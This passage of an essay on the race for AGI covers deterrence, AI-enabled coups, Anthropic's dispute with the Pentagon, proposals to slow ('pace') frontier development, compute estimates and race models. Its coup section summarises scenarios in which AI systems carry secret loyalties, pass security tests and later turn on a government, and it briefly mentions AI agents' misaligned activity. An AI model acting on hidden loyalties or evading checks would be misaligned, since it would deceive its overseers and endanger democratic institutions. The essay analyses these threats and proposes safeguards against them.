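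This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable. If both sides became resilient, neither would gain much from sabotage. But if the United States alone did, China could no longer stop an American bid for dominance without going to war, and the security dilemma would return. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning of what frightened rivals might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

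### Would a clear lead deter war?

Supporters of a democratic lead can argue that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because each side thinks it might win. A rival that is clearly behind would have more reason to negotiate, because it would have less hope of winning.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, looks at what could tempt states to use force over AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

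This suggests that China would be less likely to attack a leading America than *The Manhattan Trap* implies, but also that the leader could be the one to start a war. If only democracies had AGI, their leaders would have to decide whether to use force to stop others from getting it. The finding comes from reasoning about scenarios, since nobody has ever had a monopoly on AGI. It also depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, summarises the paper as saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

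A lead would also deter some wars better than others. In a conventional war, Fearon argues, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may outbid a much stronger one. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A lead in AI would therefore do little to make China give way on something it considered vital.

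A democratic lead in AGI could help protect territory that democracies want to defend. Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers once more than one state had it, because attackers have to expose themselves to take ground. If China gained better targeting first, it could disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A democratic lead that made Taiwan and the forces supporting it harder to destroy could deter such an attack without threatening the survival of the Chinese state.

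A lead also takes time to build. If Chinese leaders believed it would become decisive, they would have the strongest reason to act before it did. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the lead would still be growing in 2028. Mueller lists reassurance, for example through openness or agreements to share technology, as one way to prevent an attack. A coalition could also try to show that it did not aim to neutralise China's nuclear weapons, but it would struggle to convince China while seeking military superiority.

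## Would AGI built in a democracy serve everyone?

Suppose a democracy builds AGI first, keeps it under control and avoids a war. Whoever runs the system, perhaps a president, a security agency or the head of a company, would still decide what it does. Whether everyone benefits then depends on questions that have little to do with China, such as who can overrule those people and who receives the profits.

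### Seizing power without followers

A ruler's need for people to carry out orders, which limits repression in dictatorships, also protects democracies. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government has to find officers who will pass on the order and soldiers who will obey it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A handful of people, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

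- A head of government or military commander replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law says.
- The leaders of an AI project train a secret loyalty into their models. Military robots built on those models pass every security test and later turn on the government.
- A few insiders keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack, persuade people and design weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

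If AI systems build their own successors, they could also pass on a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for such loyalties, developers to share access to their best systems with several institutions, and governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and like automated repression, it would require AI that reliably obeys. Replacing soldiers would take large numbers of robots, which legislators would have to fund, so a democracy would get some warning. Hoarding a capable model is much easier to hide. Companies already hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though it announced the model.

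### One Western project or several?

A crash programme would probably merge the leading American laboratories into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, weighs that idea against leaving several projects in place. The main trade-offs are:

| | For one project | For several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Western developers stop competing with one another | Regulation could slow them anyway, and competition sometimes rewards safer products |
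| Racing with China | Pooled chips could widen the lead and leave time for a pause | China has less reason to pool its own chips, and companies may innovate faster |
| Theft | There are fewer systems to guard, and the government can help | Each project is a less tempting target |
| Power | The government could build checks into the project's design | Rivals can expose abuses and have to sell their best systems to keep up |

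A longer lead might not make a single project more careful. If leaders had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if their lead gave them time.

Hadshar and Davidson think it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, and they tentatively guess it would be worse because it concentrates power. A government could reduce that concentration by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. It could also limit the project's rights to make money or lobby politicians. But officials can abandon such rules more easily than they can abolish competition between projects, and Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would stop a project from ignoring its restrictions once it had enormous power.

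One objection is that each extra project adds another chance that somebody builds an AGI that escapes control. People who think loss of control is much more likely than a coup may therefore still prefer a single, closely watched laboratory. A compromise would be to let one project do all the pre-training but ban it from doing anything else, while private companies fine-tune and sell the resulting models. This would end the domestic race to pre-train ever larger models, but someone would still have to enforce the ban.

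Forethought also expects any AGI project to work closely with the US government. Having several companies build AGI would check that government's power only if they could refuse its requests, as one company tried to do in 2026.

### The limits Amodei would set

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks four actors by how likely they are to misuse AI to seize power, with the CCP first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies last. He admits that it is awkward to say this about AI companies as the head of one. He wants democracies to stay ahead, but worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a government could use them to get around the laws and norms that keep its army and spies from turning on its own citizens.

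Amodei considers two uses of AI "entirely illegitimate": mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a country's own people. Existing law may not prevent such surveillance. He thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation people have in public. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

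Fully autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei is less strict about them because they could help defend a country like Taiwan. He mainly fears that too few "fingers on the button" could let one person command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive provide oversight. He is similarly cautious about using AI to plan national strategy.

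These limits leave open at what scale ordinary police work becomes mass surveillance, and how many people should have to approve a drone attack. A company also cannot pass the laws Amodei asks for; it can only put restrictions in its contracts.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

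It had different reasons for each. Amodei wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and is legal only where the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability, but it did not accept. Mass propaganda, which his essay treats as equal to surveillance, was not one of the two exceptions.

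The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Common Dreams reported. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its refusal to let a company set terms has some democratic force, since Americans elect a president but not Anthropic's managers. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the military, and it had little means of interfering with them. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce its two bans technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

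On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential, though it could hardly be both.

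Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

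Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

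On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, and that the law required no proof of malice. The majority also found that Hegseth acted because negotiations failed, whereas Lin had found that he acted because Anthropic spoke out.

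Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing seems likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stands. Contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with its fear that Anthropic might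 sabotage it.

The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Competition between several AGI projects makes it harder for one company to dominate a country, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that says no. A limit that applied to every supplier would have to come from Congress or the courts.

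### What companies promised at the White House

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Signatories agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the matter, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

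He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still help by finding problems that managers had missed or hidden, if the auditor is independent and publishes the results. But audits do not limit what a government may do with a company's models or give the public a share of the profits.

The accord also depends heavily on the president's goodwill. A company that broke its promises might anger him, but a company that kept them and refused a government request might anger him too, as Anthropic had found. Amodei himself doubts that ordinary corporate governance can cope with powerful AI. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. Those promises would address the danger of a coup more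 directly than the accord does, but they would also need a law to enforce them.

### Who would get the gains?

Even a well-governed AGI could make a few shareholders very rich and put many other people out of work. A country can spread the gains through taxes, shared ownership or cheap access to the technology.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an annual tax on large American companies, paid in shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and on landowners, who would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. The shares would give people a stake in AI companies' growth even if wages fell. But only Congress could create such a fund, so the proposal does not guarantee anyone a payment.

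OpenAI's charitable foundation has a firmer claim, because it owns part of the company. It received about 26 per cent in a restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring also removed a cap on investors' returns, and all profits above that cap were to go to the non-profit. The foundation's directors choose whom to help, and the public can't demand a payment. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That could be a very large sum, because the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the donors choose the causes, and the pledge does not cover what outside shareholders earn.

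To include people abroad, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if these ever reach a substantial share of the world's output. The money could go to any country, and signing would cost companies little while such profits seem unlikely. But the contract would be hard to enforce once the profits arrived, because the company would then be one of the richest organisations in history.

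Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner would all share the benefits of AGI with other countries, but only under certain conditions. None of their offers is a treaty, and a future American government could withdraw any of them.

Cheap access to AI may matter more than gifts. Forethought argues that competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better AI to more people at lower prices, and that a single project would lack this incentive. Lower prices would help a hospital in Nairobi even if the US government didn't care about Kenya. But the hospital would have to trust that the service would continue, and Anthropic's block on Claude in June 2026 gave it reason to doubt that. An open-weight model would be less exposed to US government decisions, but also less capable.

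Only the foundation's shareholding already gives someone other than investors and employees a legal right to part of the gains. The other arrangements are proposals, pledges or conditional offers. Winning the race would not make them binding, and it might remove one reason for generosity, since a coalition with no serious rival would have less need to win other countries over.

### Do voters want a race?

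The gains would also have to justify risks that citizens never agreed to take. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

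The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should be delayed until it was proven safe and controllable, or never built, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

The Gallup result is more persuasive, because Schmidt's think tank was set up to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China and had no obvious interest in showing that Americans would accept slower progress. But Gallup asked people to choose between speed and rules, not whether they would accept a Chinese lead. Someone could want strict rules and still want America to stay ahead. The surveys are therefore good evidence that few Americans want to race at full speed, but not that Americans oppose keeping a lead. Both surveys also cover only one democracy and predate the Hugging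 Face attack.

### Can a democracy correct its mistakes in time?

Supporters of a democratic lead can admit all these faults and reply that democracies can fix them. Journalists expose abuses, courts strike down illegal orders and voters remove governments. Aschenbrenner's defence of democracy relies on these checks, and the Pentagon dispute gives him some support. A company sued its own country's military during a war, and a judge examined the government's reasons and overturned most of the punishment. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to do the same.

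But this came six months after Trump's order, and the rest of the case was still unsettled in late November. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in the two years between congressional elections. Amodei wrote in January that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. A law based on what AI could do when the debate began might be out of date by the time it took effect.

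This delay matters more for some mistakes than for others. If Congress taxes AI companies too lightly, a later Congress can tax them more and compensate some of the people who lost out. Mass surveillance is harder to undo, because officials can use it against the very people who are trying to end it. The leaders of a successful coup with AI soldiers would abolish the elections and courts that could have removed them.

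A democracy can therefore settle taxes and benefits as it goes along, but it needs limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and secret loyalties before AI is capable enough to make any of these decisive. Racing at full speed makes this harder because it leaves less time to pass such laws. A country that kept a lead and used some of it to pass them would have a better claim to be building AGI for everyone.

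## Can democracies slow down and keep their lead?

A country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to gain time for better laws and safer models. Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wants the leading American companies to improve their models more slowly while the US government holds China back. Whether this could work depends on how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down, and on whether China would slow down too.

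### Why Amodei changed his mind

Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could hardly act as agents, deceive people or hack. Studying them to learn how to align later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have these abilities, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from their faults.

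Two things persuaded him to call for a slowdown. The first was the pace of AI progress. He says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them. He believes that if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, alignment researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

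His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The team checks how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and reports incidents. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements, so Amodei wants governments to grant a waiver.
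3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks policymakers not to sell China advanced chips and to act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express reports that he also wants better protection against model theft.

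In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express columnist thinks Amodei never resolves the tension between slowing down and widening the lead. The two aims are compatible in principle, because the United States can slow its own work while export controls slow China's. It is harder to know how China would respond. The columnist cites a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. If the model is right, export controls can give the United States more time but cannot make China want to slow down.

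### Who agreed and who refused

More than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies called for something similar before Amodei did. In July 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reports, they asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei's plan starts with the companies and ends with international agreements, though he does not insist on that order.

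Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that companies do not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before they begin. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the technology.

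These endorsements committed the companies to very little, since letting evaluators in does not oblige a company to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released them faster without Amodei's essay.

Trump rejected pacing because it might help China. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, argues more specifically that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also attacked the essay. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes it as calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's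 AI development".

### What Amodei added in November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two principles are a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a general rule for pacing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes this rule as blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

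The most concrete idea is the speed limit, which would make a company that trained a significantly more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, because it stops each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next and gives people time to study the new model.

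Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety research. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used in his race model. He used the group's own model to estimate how much delay each waiting period would cause if companies observed it throughout the period of rapid progress:

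| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

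Qian estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and pre-training matters less than it did. He cites an estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose customers because of the delay even if it makes little difference to the speed of the whole field.

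Any legal limit would also need a way to measure progress. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it mostly reflects pre-training, so a company could keep to a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at hacking.

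Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could block it. The Pentagon dispute makes this a serious concern because, according to one court, the government that would gain this power over Anthropic had already punished it illegally. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but this would help only if courts enforced it quickly.

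### How much would halving compute cost?

Suppose a company's training compute grows fivefold each year, so that it doubles about every five months. If a new rule halves the company's compute and growth then continues at the old rate, the company stays about five months behind where it would have been. It pays this cost once, not every year. If growth multiplies compute by *g* each year, the loss in months is

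12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

Better algorithms also get more out of each chip. If they triple the value of a given amount of compute each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the company makes up for the halving in about three months.

The growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, though they list an estimate of tenfold. The assumption that training compute grows fivefold a year may be too high. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it grew 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and only 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. If compute grew 3.9-fold a year and algorithms did not improve, halving compute would cause a six-month delay.

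Estimates of what a compute advantage is worth give another check. IFP calculated that having 16 times as much compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to an analysis that ChinaTalk published in December 2026. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025, equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. Converting both to the cost of a single halving gives similar results:

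| Assumption | Months lost by halving compute |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 5 times a year, algorithms do not improve | 5.2 |
| Compute grows 5 times, algorithms improve 3 times | 3.1 |
| Compute grows 5 times, algorithms improve 10 times | 2.1 |
| 16 times the compute is worth 13 months | 3.3 |
| 10 times the compute is worth 1 to 2 years | 3.6 to 7.2 |

The American lead in spring 2026 was about four to eight months. Halving compute could therefore erase most of it if China kept its pace.

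This calculation leaves out several things. Companies also need compute for experiments, so halving it would slow the search for better algorithms. If algorithms then improved only twofold a year instead of threefold, the company would lose almost two more months every year. A month's delay would also matter much more if AI research were accelerating. On the other hand, the company could use the compute it saved for safety research or to serve customers.

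Halving compute would be far stricter than ordinary safety laws. Alexander looked at bills in California and New York that require companies to test for dangerous abilities and publish their safety policies. He estimates the tests would cost OpenAI about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of what it might spend on training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him the true cost, including staff and delays, was closer to 1 per cent of training spending, and he allows another 1 per cent for stricter rules later. With that total of 2 per cent, an American compute advantage of ten to one would fall to about 9.8 to one. At the rates in the table, the loss equals less than a week of progress.

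Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who say that even modest safety rules would let China win, but it does not apply to Amodei's waiting period, which would stop a company from using its best model in its own research for months.

### Could the United States rely on its compute?

Parrack (2026), writing for Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can slow AI development and stay ahead because its main advantage is its compute, not its lead of a few months in models. He estimates the compute advantage at about nine to one. One policy he considers is a cap on the compute that companies use for research, while they continue to sell AI.

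Other estimates suggest that nine to one is cautious. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria says the United States has the equivalent of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips, while China has the equivalent of about one million in chips of its own design and can rent almost another million abroad. His interviewer takes this to mean a ratio of at least ten to one.

A single leading American company has a smaller compute advantage over a similar Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this advantage is about 3.5 to one, and that it would make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The American company could still match its rival's speed with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

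The same advantage in compute would also help the United States use AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. It could run several AI systems to defend its networks for every one that China used to attack them.

Parrack also thinks pacing may delay companies less than it appears to. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to pauses and a cancelled release, and it has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. If more careful work prevents such failures, it might be no slower overall. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise wipe out the lead overnight. Both benefits depend on companies using the time well, since a company that slows down can still misconfigure a test.

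One of three objections Parrack raises to his own argument is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If the Chinese company in his comparison held a third of its country's compute, pooling would reduce the American company's advantage from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. China has shown little sign of doing this so far. The US government could respond by letting American companies work together, though that would concentrate power in the way Hadshar and Davidson fear.

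Another objection is that export controls might fail. This is the most serious one, because the whole argument depends on them. Alexander cites an IFP calculation that one proposed change to the rules on chip sales would have cut the American compute advantage from somewhere between 10x and 30x to about 2x. China also imported roughly 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. These machines print the circuits on chips, and if the imports continue, according to *The Lithography Lever*, China could approach parity in making AI chips within a decade. The compute advantage may therefore last long enough for a slowdown of a year or two, but the United States cannot count on it for much longer.

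Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might fall behind by accident. Its larger supply of compute would probably let it recover if it noticed quickly and progress remained gradual. Noticing would be harder if Chinese companies kept their best models private, as Anthropic says some have begun to do. A lapse of a few months might be much harder to reverse if AI research had started to accelerate.

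### Why China would slow down too

Sacks assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's analysis concludes that China would probably slow down too, because its companies depend on American progress. They can distil American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data and practice tasks that get cheaper after a few months. Some also benefit from stolen secrets.

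ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work in these ways. The larger figure comes mainly from IFP's calculation based on compute. IFP also estimates that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. It had little direct evidence on distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, so this estimate could be off by several months.

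The analysis considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, a law limits the compute that American companies can use for research or the work they can hand over to AI. The companies make less progress, so China has less to copy. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

In the second case, companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model back for longer while they test it. If China gains about six months of progress by following the leader, a six-month delay removes roughly that gain. The true gap might stay the same or grow. The gap in released models could shrink, though, because the newest American model on sale would be six months older, and critics would say China was catching up.

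Release delays are therefore better for keeping a lead, but worse for preventing loss of control inside a company. For example, holding a model back from customers would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. Delays would mainly help against misuse by outsiders. ChinaTalk suggests combining delays with limits on research.

American companies have already made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting suspicious accounts have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways round these defences. Chinese companies can still learn from the code American models write and the steps they take, because customers have to see those.

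*The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks. That is too soon to be sure the controls were the cause. If they work, the American lead should grow, but Chinese companies will depend less on new American models, so an American slowdown will slow them less.

### Would pacing be a gift to China?

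*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the race, which are reaching superintelligence first and building the open-weight model that everyone else uses. Under the plan, a company should be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw published weights. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

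He is right that such a rule would make it hard to publish frontier models. But China took the lead in open-weight models before any American slowdown, so moving faster at the frontier would not reverse that lead. A law could also exempt weaker models, which are enough for many users in poorer countries. His objection is therefore a better reason to write the rules carefully than to reject pacing.

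When people in Washington told Qian that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could comfortably pace AI development, she asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks people change the target because they confuse the lead in models with China's other strengths, such as its electricity supply, talent and surveillance data.

She argues that most of these strengths matter little for frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American ones in 2025. If she is right, Washington will not slow down just because its lead grows. Supporters of pacing would have to say in advance how large a lead is enough and how much of it they would give up by slowing down.

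### Is a year or two long enough?

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the companies to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

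Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align it, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

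Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so neither Amodei's year or two nor Lifland's many years is more than a judgement.

If ChinaTalk's figures are right and China could no longer follow American work, the United States could give up about 13 or 14 months of progress on its own before China drew level. That is near the bottom of Amodei's range and would use up the whole lead he wants to protect. With more compute, the United States could probably then keep pace with China while spending more on safety, but it would fall behind if it slowed further and China did not.

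## Could rivals agree not to race?

If democracies want to slow down by more than their lead over China, they need China to slow down too. Each side would need a reason to keep an agreement to slow down and a way to check that the other was keeping it.

### Why the answer depends on the game

People who think an agreement is impossible usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, each country ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's ranking first in each pair:

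| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A would rather win (4) than hold back too (3). If B races, A would rather race too (2) than lose (1). So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3. Because each would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, an agreement lasts only if the punishment for cheating outweighs that gain.

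*The Manhattan Trap* instead describes a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to winning alone:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so good inspections might be enough to hold it together.

An online essay, *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds "Deadlock", in which both rivals prefer a race to mutual restraint and so have nothing to negotiate. This happens if their leaders think a catastrophe is very unlikely and value winning more than they fear losing. Trump, who has called fear of AI a "hoax", sometimes talks as if he thinks this way.

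### The Leuven model

Which game two countries are playing depends on what their leaders believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to show how. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. Most of the team are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, two work with the Future of Life Institute, and another, Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

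The model has four parameters:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
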